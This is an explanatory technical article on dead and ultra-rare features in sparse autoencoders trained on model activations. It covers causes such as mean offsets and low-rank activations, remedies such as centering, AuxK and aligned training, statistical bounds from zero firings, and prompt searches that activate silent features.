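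Centering is older than this explanation for it. According to Simon and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues started b at the mean in 2023, but later SAEs from Anthropic dropped the step. The choice of average also matters, because in four of the 19 models a few tokens with extremely long activations pull the ordinary mean away from the typical token. In one layer of the vision model DINOv3-B, subtracting the ordinary mean raised the share of non-firing features from 58% to 92%. Subtracting the geometric median, which a few extreme tokens hardly affect, reduced the share to zero.

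### When centering is not enough

The middle layer of Evo1, a model trained on DNA sequences, is the exception among the middle layers the team used for training. Centering reduced the share of features that did not fire at the start only from 96% to 73%, and 58% still did not fire after training. TopK caused all the remaining deaths.

Evo1's activations have 4,096 dimensions, but four directions account for 99% of their variation. An idealized case shows how this can leave features dead. Suppose that, after centering, every activation is some number s times one fixed direction u. Each pre-activation is then s times wᵢ · u. When s is positive, the k features with the largest wᵢ · u fire, and when s is negative, the k with the smallest do. So at most 2k features can ever fire, however varied the inputs are. With k = 64, that is 128 out of 8,192, and the other 98% are dead.

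Whitening, which rescales the activations so that every direction varies equally, reduced the share of dead features to zero in Evo1 and in every other affected layer. It also changes what the SAE learns, because errors in directions that hardly varied before now count as much as errors in the main ones. Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed starting the features inside the high-variation directions instead, which leaves the activations unchanged. Simon and colleagues found that on Evo1 this works only if all features start in one or two dimensions, which defeats the purpose of a large dictionary.

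Simon and colleagues also acknowledge that they concentrated on TopK SAEs and the residual stream, the main vector that passes from layer to layer, and that they do not know why outliers are severe in some architectures and mild in others. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs also benefit from centering, but they lose more features during training because of the sparsity penalty. In one centered ReLU SAE with a strong penalty, the share of non-firing features rose from zero to about 80%. For JumpReLU SAEs on Evo1 and AlphaFold3, centering eliminated dead features only in SAEs where more than 640 features fired per input, ten times the intended number.

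### Resampling, ghost gradients and AuxK

Dead features were a known problem in SAEs trained on language models before anyone measured γ. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with about 2 million features on GPT-2 small without any measures to prevent dead features. They found that up to 90% of the features were dead, meaning they had not fired in 10 million tokens. They also cite an SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained at Anthropic in 2024, in which only 12 million of 34 million features were alive.

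A mean offset probably explains little of the 90%. GPT-2 has a low γ, and Gao and colleagues say they initialized b at the geometric median in their SAEs. They also report that features stop firing during training, and that larger dictionaries lose a larger share. Simon and colleagues used 8,192 features for most of the SAEs they trained on real activations, and at that size they could train SAEs with no dead features on every language model they tried. Their theory accounts well for the protein and vision models but doesn't explain why very large dictionaries for language models lose so many features.

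Researchers have mostly responded by reviving features during training. Bricken and colleagues introduced **resampling**, which periodically replaces the weights of features that have stopped firing. The new weights point towards activations that the SAE reconstructs badly. Because resampling discards the old weights, it works regardless of why a feature stopped firing, but it can also erase a silent feature that had learned something useful about rare text. Gao and colleagues resampled four times while training their comparison SAEs for GPT-2, and these SAEs ended up with few dead features.

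**Ghost gradients**, a 2024 proposal by Jermyn and Templeton at Anthropic, keep an inactive feature's weights and give it an artificial gradient. The method computes a second reconstruction from the inactive features alone and sends gradients back through it. This reconstruction uses the exponential of the pre-activation instead of the ReLU, so features below zero also get a signal. The signal shrinks exponentially as the pre-activation falls, so a feature at −10 gets about 8,000 times less than one at −1. Simon and colleagues suspect that this is why ghost gradients did not revive features that died from a mean offset in their tests, but they have not confirmed it.

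**AuxK**, the method of Gao and colleagues, adds a third term to the loss. It takes the error e that the main reconstruction leaves and asks the dead features to reconstruct it, using typically the 512 with the highest pre-activations:

L_aux = ‖e − ê‖²

Here ê is the dead features' reconstruction of the error. The term usually has a weight of 1/32 in the loss and adds about 10% to the computation. Gao and colleagues used AuxK and also initialized each feature's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction. Together the two methods account for most of the improvement, including the result of 7% dead features in the SAE with 16 million features.

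AuxK can help a feature that has a positive pre-activation but is repeatedly left out of the TopK selection. Simon and colleagues point out that it cannot directly help a feature whose pre-activation is always negative, because it applies a ReLU first. It does reduce the number of such features indirectly, by keeping up pre-activations that would otherwise fall below zero while the TopK selection is changing. In their experiments, this was enough for γ between about 10 and 20. At 30 and above, most of the always-negative features had been negative from the start, and AuxK made little difference. On the middle layer of ESM3, about 75% of features did not fire after ordinary training, compared with about 25% with AuxK and almost none with centering.

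### Two proposals from 2026

Resampling, ghost gradients and AuxK all act on features that have already stopped firing. Two papers from 2026 propose changing how the SAE works to keep features from dying.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, start from the observation that nothing in the usual loss forces a feature's encoder weights and decoder direction to agree. They call the product wᵢ · vᵢ the alignment score. In published SAEs for three language models, the scores formed two groups, one of well-aligned features and one near zero. Their method forces the score to be exactly 1. Training adjusts a free vector aᵢ, and the encoder weights are that vector plus whatever multiple of vᵢ makes the product come out right:

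wᵢ = aᵢ + ((1 − aᵢ · vᵢ) / ‖vᵢ‖²) vᵢ

With ordinary training, about 20% of the features in the ReLU SAEs with 4,096 features were dead. Aligned training left almost none dead on both Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, two small open language models, and also improved reconstruction. A different modification, p-annealing, gradually makes the sparsity penalty resemble a count of firing features. Used alone, it left about 27% of features dead, but adding aligned training reduced that share to nearly zero.

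The constraint does not mathematically guarantee that every feature fires, although Brzozowski and Chung say it removes dead features structurally. In the made-up SAE, every encoder vector equals its decoder direction and has length one, so every alignment score is 1, yet feature 4 fires on neither token. The constraint ensures only that the encoder responds to the feature's own decoder direction, and the model may never produce an activation near that direction. The near-zero death rates are an experimental result, and Brzozowski and Chung list testing only two small model families as a limitation.

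Chaudhry and colleagues attribute dead features to dictionaries whose features point in similar directions. With such a dictionary and an L1 penalty, a slight change in an activation can abruptly change the best choice of features for it, and a one-step encoder has trouble learning such a rule. Some features end up with negative pre-activations on every input, which the researchers call feature starvation. Their remedy gives each feature its own L1 penalty, based on how active the feature has recently been, and adds a penalty on the squares of the feature values.

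| Model and L0 | Dead, TopK | Dead, new method | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, about 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 |
| Pythia 70M, about 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, about 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, about 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. On Llama, the new method keeps many more features alive but has much lower explained variance. On Pythia at the lowest L0, it keeps fewer features alive and also has lower explained variance. The TopK SAEs ran without AuxK, so the comparison does not show whether the method beats TopK as researchers normally train it.

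The paper's account of why the method works is inconsistent. Its formula gives the most active features the smallest L1 penalties and inactive ones the largest, but its discussion of the results attributes the improvement to stronger penalties on highly active features. The paper also notes that limited sampling may explain some of the remaining inactivity on Llama, since highly specialized features may need more than the 400 million training tokens to become active. If so, the 39.3% includes some silent features.

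### What the weights alone can show

All these percentages come from running text, proteins or images through a model. Two tests use only the SAE's weights.

In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) trained SAEs with an extra table that supplies a base reconstruction for each token, and they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. After training on GPT-2 small, they computed the cosine similarity between each feature's encoder weights and its decoder direction, which is 1 when the two point the same way. They happened to find a group of features clustered around 0.9, which were almost exactly the features whose activation never rose above 3.

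The likely reason is that training pulls the two vectors apart in any feature it updates often, so a feature whose vectors still nearly match has hardly changed since the start. The test therefore works only if the two vectors start equal. If they start as independent random directions, a feature that training never updated will have a similarity near zero, typically about 0.04 in 768 dimensions. With aligned training, every feature has an alignment score of 1, so the score carries no information. This also explains how Dooms and Wilhelm can treat high agreement as a bad sign while Brzozowski and Chung treat low agreement as one.

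Even with the right starting weights, the similarity measures only how much training changed a feature. Many features in the high-similarity group did fire, though weakly, so they are not dead in the strict sense. A feature that training barely changed might also fire strongly on text that was not in the training data.

The other test can prove death. Suppose that x − b is never longer than some number M, whatever the input. The product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, so

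pᵢ ≤ M‖wᵢ‖ + cᵢ

If cᵢ is at or below −M‖wᵢ‖, the pre-activation can never exceed zero, so the feature is dead. For JumpReLU, it is enough that cᵢ + M‖wᵢ‖ is at or below the threshold θᵢ.

The proof holds only if M is a true upper bound on the length of x − b. Gao and colleagues scale every activation to length one before passing it to the SAE, so x − b can't be longer than 1 + ‖b‖ for any input. Without such scaling, the longest activation in a corpus gives only an estimate of M, which an unusual token might exceed. The test also needs the feature to have a strongly negative bias. Gao and colleagues' formula for TopK has no feature biases, so the test can't prove that any feature in such an SAE never fires.

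For TopK with biases, the proof that the made-up SAE's fifth feature is dead extends to a general rule. Feature i can never rank among the top k if at least k other features j satisfy

cⱼ − cᵢ > M‖wⱼ − wᵢ‖

because each of them then has a higher pre-activation on every possible input. In practice this requires k near-copies of the feature with larger biases.

If a ReLU feature has encoder weights of length 1 and the maximum activation length M is 25, a bias of −30 proves that the feature is dead, because its pre-activation can't rise above −5. With a bias of −20, the pre-activation could reach +5, so the feature might fire. An activation of length 25 would make it fire if the angle between the activation and the encoder weights were less than about 37 degrees, because the cosine of that angle has to exceed 20/25. Shorter activations would have to lie closer to the encoder weights, and those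 of length 20 or less could not make the feature fire.

In 768 dimensions, fewer than one random direction in 10¹⁷⁰ falls inside a cone that wide. But a model's activations are far from random, and training may have turned the encoder weights towards some of those activations before the feature stopped firing. The weights alone are not enough to determine whether any text produces an activation inside the cone.

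## Features that fire almost never

An SAE feature that is not dead may still fire only ten times in 100 million tokens. Those ten firings could mark something rare in text, or the feature could have learned nothing during training.

### Two humps in the histogram

Firing rates within one SAE span several powers of ten, so researchers plot them as a histogram with a logarithmic rate axis. The height of each bar is the number of features with rates in that range. Features that never fired can't be plotted on this axis, because zero has no logarithm, so researchers count them separately.

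Bricken and colleagues used these histograms as a quick check on their training runs. Ideally, every feature would have been either meaningful or completely dead, but many of the histograms had two humps. In an SAE they call A/16, one hump was around a firing rate of 10⁻⁵ (one token in 100,000) and the other around 10⁻⁷ (one in 10 million). They named the group that fired less often the "ultralow density cluster", using "density" to mean firing rate. Their informal impression was that almost all features in the more frequent group were interpretable and almost none in the ultralow group were.

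*Towards Monosemanticity* focuses on an SAE called A/1, which has 4,096 features. Of these, 168 (4.1%) fired on none of 100 million tokens. Another 292 (7.1%) fired on fewer than one token in a million and were unusual in other ways too. The paper excludes both groups from its later analyses, so its interpretability results for A/1 describe the other 3,636 features.

With a large dictionary and a strong L1 penalty, the two groups of features often overlap in how frequently they fire, so the firing rate alone cannot separate them. In these cases, Bricken and colleagues also looked at each feature's bias cᵢ and the dot product wᵢ · vᵢ of its encoder weights and decoder direction. When they plotted all three quantities, the group that fires more often was clearly separate.

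Their resampling missed most of these features because it replaced only features that had not fired for 12,500 training steps, or about 102 million tokens. A feature with a rate of 10⁻⁷ fires about ten times in that window, so resampling almost never replaced it.

A cut-off on the firing rate can also remove features worth keeping. The higher-frequency hump in A/16 is around 0.001%, so a threshold of 0.01% would discard most of its features along with the ultralow-frequency ones.

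### Nanda's replication

Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whom Bricken and colleagues invited to comment on their paper, repeated the experiment on a different one-layer language model. He found no dead features, but about 60% of his features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. That cut-off is 100 times higher than the one for A/1, so the 60% and the 7% are not directly comparable. Nanda's rare features still formed a separate hump. He suspected that his simpler way of resetting features might explain why he had so many.

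The encoder weights of these features nearly all pointed the same way, and 97.5% of them had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the group's average direction. In the 2,048 dimensions of that layer, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Their decoder directions had little in common. Features with nearly parallel encoder weights tend to fire together, and Nanda found one input on which 95% of the group fired.

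A second SAE, trained from different random starting weights, had a group of rare features with almost the same shared direction (a similarity of 0.96). Nanda took this as a sign that the direction reflected something real in the language model, but he could not work out what. When he trained an SAE whose weights had to stay perpendicular to that direction, a group of rare features still formed, with a new shared direction.

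Nanda later trained SAEs on a two-layer model with the same settings and got a different mix, with some dead features and fairly few ultra-rare ones. One of these SAEs had no dead features. He had also switched from the layer's neuron activations to its output, so either change could explain the difference.

### A constant input that acts as a bias

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes, offers an explanation for the shared direction. The rare features have almost all their encoder weight on a small number of the language model's neurons that are only weakly active on all text. Ordinary features have similar weights on those neurons but also have large weights on others.

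The explanation is that whenever a feature without a useful decoder direction fires, it adds to the L1 penalty without reducing the reconstruction error. Training therefore adjusts the feature's weights to make it fire less, which pushes its weights on most neurons towards zero.

The weakly active neurons are different because the SAE subtracts a shared bias b before encoding. If neuron j is always close to zero, the encoder receives xⱼ − bⱼ ≈ −bⱼ, which is nearly the same for every token. Multiplying this input by a weight gives a nearly constant value, which acts like a bias.

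Suppose there are two such neurons, and their entries in b are 0.2 and 0.1. The encoder then receives about −0.2 and −0.1 from them on every token. For a feature with weights of 2 and 1 on these neurons, this adds about −0.4 − 0.1 = −0.5 to the pre-activation, which has the same effect as lowering the feature's bias cᵢ by 0.5.

Many features end up with the same encoder weights because every useless feature gets the same push, whatever its starting weights. When a feature fires, the slope of the loss for its encoder weights is (λ − 2(e · vᵢ))(x − b). If the feature is useless, e · vᵢ is close to zero on average, which leaves roughly λ(x − b). Each update subtracts a small multiple of x − b from the weights, and on the two weak neurons this always means adding a small multiple of (0.2, 0.1). The decoder directions don't get a common push of this kind.

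This also explains the agreement between Nanda's two SAEs. Both were trained on activations from the same language model, so their inputs included the same weak neurons and they probably learned similar values of b. The direction can therefore depend on the language model without representing any concept in it. The same mechanism could explain why 95% of the rare features fired on one input. If a token makes the weak neurons unusually active, the negative contribution becomes positive for all of these features at once.

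Anthropic concludes that the cluster arises mainly because the L1 penalty suppresses features before they reach a useful direction. Anthropic also reports confirming some implications on larger models, but it gives no figures and asks readers to treat the results as preliminary.

Results from SAEs without an L1 penalty fit this conclusion. Gao and colleagues found that the logarithms of the firing rates in their TopK SAEs for GPT-2 small roughly followed a bell curve, with no second hump. But these SAEs also used AuxK, which may have revived features that almost never fired, and were trained on activations from a different part of the language model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. The histogram of firing rates also used only 15 million tokens, too few to reveal a group of features with rates around 10⁻⁸.

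### Why dying slows down

A commenter on Nanda's replication suggested that the ultra-rare features are dying and that training stopped too early. A feature gets a gradient only when it fires, so each update that makes it fire less often also delays its next update.

To see how strong this effect can be, suppose that every firing lowers a feature's rate by 10%. Reducing the rate by a factor of ten then always takes about 22 firings, but these take longer and longer to accumulate:

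| Fall in firing rate | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ | about 85 million |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ | about 850 million |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ | about 8.5 billion |

The last step alone would take longer than the whole training run of A/1, which used about 8 billion tokens. On this account, a useless feature's final firing rate depends on when training stops and has little to do with how often anything occurs in text.

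As evidence for this, Bricken and colleagues saw more of the ultralow features die when they trained for longer. The commenter also pointed to their plot of biases and encoder–decoder products, in which the ultralow features had strongly negative biases, as one would expect if training had pushed them towards silence. The encoder–decoder products of these features were scattered around zero, while those of ordinary features were close to 1.

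In Nanda's SAE, the rare features had similarly scattered products but no unusually negative biases. Anthropic's later explanation can account for this, since the weights on weakly active neurons can have the same effect as a negative bias.

The commenter's argument also predicts that the rates keep falling, but Nanda's rare features began to fire more often after about 1.6 billion training tokens. By 2 billion tokens, most had rates between about 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. Nanda reset all features with rates below 10⁻⁵ every 120 million tokens, so many rare features had little time to die. But the resets no longer affected features above 10⁻⁵, and their rates still rose, so slow dying may explain Anthropic's cluster better than Nanda's.

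### Rare for good reasons

Some features fire rarely simply because the dictionary is large. *Llama Scope (2024)*, a collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, reports lower firing rates in wider SAEs. All the SAEs compared allow 50 features per token, so doubling the number of features halves the average rate. *Llama Scope* counts a feature as inactive if it doesn't fire in 100,000 tokens. It considers about 10% inactive features satisfactory, and acknowledges that this group includes both ultra-rare features and possible training failures.

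Other features rarely fire because the concepts they represent rarely appear in the text. Bricken and colleagues kept finding rarer features as they enlarged the dictionary, which suggested to them that even a one-layer model represents more than they had found. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) argue that ordinary SAEs are poor at capturing rare but important concepts. They train specialized SAEs on particular subject areas, where such concepts should come up more often.

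Features that fire less often can be easier to interpret. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders (2026)* examines an SAE for Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. Almost none of the features in a high-frequency band were clearly interpretable, so the study tested 141 features between the 20th and 60th percentiles of firing rate. Of these, 61 did better than chance on a test of whether their examples belong together. This range excludes the rarest fifth of the features, where leftovers from training are most likely to be.

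### Telling a rare detector from a training residue

The firing rate alone doesn't show whether a feature detects something rare, so a researcher needs other evidence. One check is to compare the encoder weights of the rare features. A feature that detects something rare should have its own direction, but the features in Nanda's group were nearly parallel.

However, some shared orientation is normal. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports that activations cluster around a mean direction, so features can fire sparsely only if their encoder weights are nearly perpendicular to it. In a 768-dimensional space, this constraint still leaves 767 dimensions in which features can differ, so it does not explain similarities of 0.95.

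Another possible check is whether a feature reappears in a second SAE. An early post, *Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, compared each feature with its best match in a larger dictionary and found two groups, with cosine similarities near 0.3 and 1. Bricken and colleagues suspected that the two humps in firing rates partly explained this split.

Later results show that reappearance is an unreliable guide. For *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained nine SAEs on the same activations from Pythia 160M, changing only the random starting weights. The features that fired least often in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. But many features without counterparts fired more often than features that all nine SAEs shared, and some were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of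 US Supreme Court cases. Its closest match in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared features across 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2. It called a feature unstable if it reappeared in at most 5% of the other SAEs, and stable if it reappeared in at least 95%. Unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features.

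The unstable features' individual directions differed from one SAE to the next, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that each SAE divides this region differently. The unstable features fire more than a thousand times as often as those in the ultralow cluster, so the finding may not apply to that cluster.

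A more direct check is to read the text around a feature's firings and see whether it has a common subject. A feature that fires at a rate of 10⁻⁷ gives about ten examples in 100 million tokens, and several may come from copies of the same document. The examples should therefore come from different documents, and any label should correctly predict further firings. A plausible label is weak evidence by itself. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a finding that automatic labelling can produce convincing explanations even for SAEs trained on language models with random weights.

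Removing a feature shows whether it helps the reconstruction. When Nanda removed his whole group of rare features, the SAE's reconstruction score fell only from 92% to 91%. But this score is averaged over all tokens, so it can hide the benefit of a feature that fires on only one token in a million. The comparison should use only the tokens on which the feature fires.

On such a token, let e′ be the reconstruction error after the feature's contribution is removed and all other feature values stay the same. If the decoder direction has length one, removing the feature changes the squared error by

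‖e′‖² − ‖e‖² = 2fᵢ(e′ · vᵢ) − fᵢ²

A positive result means the feature was improving the reconstruction. If a feature fires with a value of 2 and e′ · vᵢ is 1.8, removing it raises the squared error by 7.2 − 4 = 3.2. If a useless feature with a random decoder direction fires with the same value, e′ · vᵢ might be only 0.1. Removing it would change the squared error by 0.4 − 4 = −3.6, improving the reconstruction.

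## Features that are silent on one corpus

A feature that fires once in 10 million tokens will probably not fire in a sample of 3 million. Researchers can use a count of zero to set an upper limit on how often the feature fires on similar text. To learn whether it fires on other text, they have to look for an input that activates it.

### What zero firings prove

Suppose that a feature fires on a share p of all tokens and that a researcher draws N tokens independently. The chance that the feature fires on none of them is

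(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e⁻ᵖᴺ

The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, the bound is about 3/N. If the feature fired more often than that, it would appear at least once in at least 95% of samples of this size.

Many researchers look up features on Neuronpedia, a public website that shows text examples for the features of published SAEs. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, by Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, reports that Neuronpedia uses a sample of 25,000 sequences of 128 tokens each, or 3.2 million tokens. If a feature never fires in that sample, the upper bound on its firing rate is 3 ÷ 3.2 million, or about 9 firings per 10 million tokens.

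A feature with a rate of 10⁻⁷, typical of the ultralow cluster that Bricken and colleagues found, is well below this bound and has a 73% chance of not firing anywhere in the sample. Even among 1,000 features exactly at the bound, about 50 would have a count of zero.

The bound also requires knowing N. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* counts dead features "across evaluation batches", but the resulting percentage means little without the number of tokens in those batches.

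### Why tokens are not independent

Tokens from one document share its subject, so a feature's firings can cluster in a few passages. Suppose a feature fires 20 times in any 128-token passage about beekeeping and nowhere else, and one passage in 100,000 is about beekeeping. Its firing rate is 20 ÷ (128 × 100,000), or about 1.6 in a million, which is above the bound for Neuronpedia's sample. That sample's 25,000 random passages would contain about five firings on average, but there is a 78% chance that none of them is about beekeeping and the feature never fires. If tokens were independent, the chance of seeing no firings would be 0.7%.

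Counting passages is therefore safer than counting tokens. If a feature never fires in 25,000 independent passages, the upper bound on the share of passages where it fires is 3 ÷ 25,000, or about one in 8,300. If the feature fires m times on average in each passage where it fires, the bound on its rate per token becomes 3m/N. For the beekeeping feature, that is 20 times the earlier figure, or about 19 in a million.

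The table gives the chance that a random sample of documents misses a subject completely.

| How common the subject is | 25,000 documents | 250,000 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 document in 10,000 | 8% | almost zero |
| 1 document in 100,000 | 78% | 8% |
| 1 document in 1,000,000 | 98% | 78% |

These figures are a best case for Neuronpedia's sample because they assume that every sequence comes from a different document and that each document's subject shows up in the 128 tokens taken from it. If an article mentions beekeeping only once, those tokens will usually miss it.

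The bound covers only text drawn in the same way as the sample, so even a billion tokens of English web pages put no limit on how often a feature fires on Thai or on assembly code. Neuronpedia's sample also uses short sequences, so a feature that fires only after the first 128 tokens of a text can't fire anywhere in it, although Gemma 2 2B accepts inputs of up to 8,192 tokens. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) point out in *ADAPT* that the datasets researchers search are typically smaller than the one used to train the language model. The model may have learned concepts from text that the search corpus doesn't contain.

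### Neurons that are off for one example

A language model's own neurons can be silent on a very small sample and still activate on other inputs. Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Matters*, gave BLOOMZ-7B the same inputs in ten languages, including English, Thai and Turkish. They called a neuron non-activated on an input if its value was zero or below on the last token of all ten translations. On a factual-knowledge task, fewer than 10% of these neurons stayed non-activated across all the examples.

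The result depends partly on looking only at last tokens. When Wang and colleagues checked every token of an input, fewer than 0.8% of the non-activated neurons stayed off for the whole input. They conclude that researchers should be cautious about pruning neurons that seem inactive (deleting them to make a model smaller).

Ten readings per neuron are very few. Even if they were independent, a count of zero would be compatible with a firing rate of up to 26%, and ten translations of one sentence are far from independent. It is therefore unsurprising that most of the neurons fired on some other example. The 10% figure also doesn't carry over to SAE features with no firings in millions of tokens, because SAE training pushes features to fire rarely, whereas BLOOMZ-7B's training did not push its neurons to do so. Voita and colleagues found many neurons in a different model that stayed off for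 more than 20 million tokens.

### Prompts built from the tokens a feature promotes

Gur-Arieh and colleagues looked for inputs that would activate 1,850 SAE features for Gemma 2 2B that had no activating examples on Neuronpedia. The features came equally from all layers and from two kinds of SAE, one applied to the residual stream and the other to the output of the MLP, the part of each layer that contains the neurons. In some of the Gemma 2 SAEs, up to 29% of the features had no known activating input.

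With no firings to go on, the team started from each feature's effect on the model's output. They used two lists of tokens:

- The first held the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses most, according to its projection onto the vocabulary.
- For the second, they set the feature to a high value while the model read random text, and recorded the tokens whose scores changed most.

They reasoned that a feature promoting words about games, for example, may also fire on text about games. They used both the promoted and the suppressed tokens, since either might relate to what activates the feature.

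From these lists they made 1,600 prompts per feature. Gemini, Google's language model, wrote 150 sentences to match descriptions of the feature. The other 1,450 prompts were the start-of-text token followed by tokens from the lists. Of these, 1,050 had between 2 and 32 tokens in random combinations, which leaves 400 with a single token. A feature counted as "revived" if any one of its prompts made it fire. (The weights did not change, so this is a search for activating inputs and not revival in the sense of training.)

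The prompts made 491 residual-stream features and 85 MLP features fire, which the paper reports as 62% and 9.1%. Those percentages imply that the team tested about 792 residual-stream features and 934 MLP features. The total is about 1,726, not the 1,850 in the sample, and rounding can't explain the gap, since it allows at most 1,737. The paper doesn't explain it either. With an equal split of 925 features of each kind, the gap would be almost entirely in the residual-stream group. If all 925 residual-stream features belong in the count, the success rate there is 53%. Either way, about a third of all the features fired.

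One of them is a residual-stream feature in layer 23. It promotes tokens about games and players, so the team generated the description "gaming, focusing on players, gameplay, and game mechanics". The prompt that made it fire was "Player Agency: Choices and consequences, branching narratives." When the team amplified the feature, the model wrote about games. It completed "We" with a sentence about a group of players looking for friends to play with.

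The input and output agree here, which is good evidence that the feature is related to games. But "gaming" is probably too broad a label. Web text often discusses games, so a feature that fired on all such discussion should have fired somewhere in the 25,000 sequences. The feature may respond to something narrower, such as interactive storytelling or headings in design documents, but we can't tell which from a single successful prompt.

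One possible cause of the large gap between the two kinds of SAE is that more of the MLP features are really dead. Another is that the prompts were worse for MLP features, because a feature's promoted tokens were a poorer guide to its effect in MLP layers. When the team amplified ordinary features and asked a language model to match the resulting text to a description, the best methods succeeded for about 66% of residual-stream features but only 45–50% of MLP features.

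### The start-token objection

Of the 576 features that fired, 423 (73%) fired on a two-token prompt made up of the start-of-text token and one token from the lists. Since only 85 of the 576 were MLP features, at least 338 of the 491 residual-stream features fired on such a prompt. Gemini's sentences made 70 of the 576 features (12%) fire.

The two-token prompts tested a kind of input that the corpus barely covers. A language model normally processes the second token of a text at the start of a longer passage, and few passages begin with a word fragment or a piece of code. Neuronpedia's sample has at most 25,000 tokens in this position, most of them presumably common opening words, while Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens.

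They also used very little text. If Gemini's sentences averaged 20 tokens, each feature's prompts added up to roughly 12,000 tokens, not counting the start tokens. A feature firing at the upper bound of 9 in 10 million would have about a 1% chance of firing on that much ordinary text. The prompts may have done so much better because the promoted tokens are a good guide to what each feature detects, or because the prompts are so unlike ordinary text that they set off features for reasons unrelated to the chosen tokens.

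A control with random tokens would help decide between these explanations, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't describe one. The control matters because each feature had many chances to fire. If a feature fires on an arbitrary 1 in 400 of the vocabulary's tokens when they follow the start token, 400 random single-token prompts would have a 63% chance of making it fire at least once. A group of such features would give a success rate close to the reported 62%, even if what they promote had no connection to what activates them.

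The control could use prompts of the same lengths with tokens drawn from the whole vocabulary. A stricter control would test each feature on prompts made for another, which keeps the same kinds of tokens and removes only their link to the feature. For two-token prompts, researchers could test every token in the vocabulary. This would take about 512,000 tokens, a sixth of Neuronpedia's sample, and would show which tokens activate each feature in that position.

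It would also help to know which of the two tokens the feature fires on. In a model like Gemma, the activation at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the start token has the same activation in every prompt. A feature that fires on the start token therefore fires on every input that begins with it. Running the model once on the start token alone would identify all these features.

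*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a family of features that fire on the start-of-text token in SAEs for another model. One feature that responds to coffee fired about as strongly on that token as on text about coffee. Firing on the start token is therefore no evidence of what a feature detects, but the feature may still detect something.

Such firings are expected in those SAEs because every text sample in the training data included the start token. Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't say whether this was also true of the Gemma SAEs. If training excluded start-token activations, it never adjusted the features' responses to them, so a firing there may be an unintended by-product of training on other tokens. If training included them, it rewarded the SAE for reconstructing them, so some features may have learned to fire on them. But a feature that fired on every start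 token should also have fired on Neuronpedia's sample, if the sequences in that sample began with the token.

The 70 features that fired on Gemini's sentences are the strongest cases. They make up about 4% of the features tested, compared with 33% for all successful prompts. The true share that responds to ordinary sentences may be higher, because a feature credited to a two-token prompt might have fired on a sentence too. The percentages for sentences and two-token prompts add up to only 85%, which suggests that the team credited each feature to one kind of prompt.

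### Firing on something and detecting a concept

By the strict definition, all 576 features are alive, because firing on any input counts, even a two-token prompt. But a feature detects a concept only if it fires on varied inputs that contain the concept and stays off on similar inputs that don't, and one firing can't show that it does both.

The distinction is especially important for inputs found by computer search. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) found that prompts optimized to produce a particular output consist largely of tokens that are rare in ordinary text. Simple classifiers could tell them apart from natural prompts using only the model's activations, even though both kinds of prompt led to similar outputs. A search can therefore produce activations that ordinary text seldom produces. An SAE trained on ordinary text was trained on few such activations,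 so a feature may fire on them without detecting anything recognisable.

Strange inputs can still be informative when they activate a feature strongly. Cardoso and colleagues asked three people to rate how clearly optimised prompts showed the pattern behind each of 60 features. Many were gibberish that mixed languages and punctuation. Ratings rose with how strongly the feature fired relative to its strongest example in a dataset (a correlation of 0.65 for one search method). Prompts that activated a feature more strongly than any text in the dataset were mostly easy to interpret. Penalising unnatural text did not make the prompts easier to interpret.

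A silent feature has no strongest example in the dataset, so researchers can't calculate this ratio for it. They can still check whether the feature fires on the same word in a normal sentence, on other texts about the same subject, and on unrelated texts of the same form. For the gaming feature, the test texts could be other notes about player choice, reviews of football games, and design notes for a kitchen. If it fired on both sets of notes but not on the reviews, the label should be about design documents.

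### Methods that search for an activating input

Gur-Arieh and colleagues' prompts depend on the guess that a feature fires on text related to what it promotes. Another approach starts with any prompt and changes it step by step to bring the feature closer to firing. Researchers had done this for image models for years by adjusting pixels a little at a time. Text is harder because tokens are discrete and can't be adjusted gradually.

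Many methods build on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a technique from research on attacking language models. GCG computes the slope of the target with respect to each possible token at each position to estimate roughly how much each replacement would help. It then tries a sample of the most promising replacements, keeps the best one and repeats. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) extends GCG to look for prompts that activate a chosen part of the model and also read naturally. *ContextBench* (2025) provides a common test for such methods that also takes fluency into account.

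A search to maximise a silent feature's value would have no gradient to follow, for the same reason that the feature gets none in training. The search should instead maximise the pre-activation, which changes even when the feature is far from firing.

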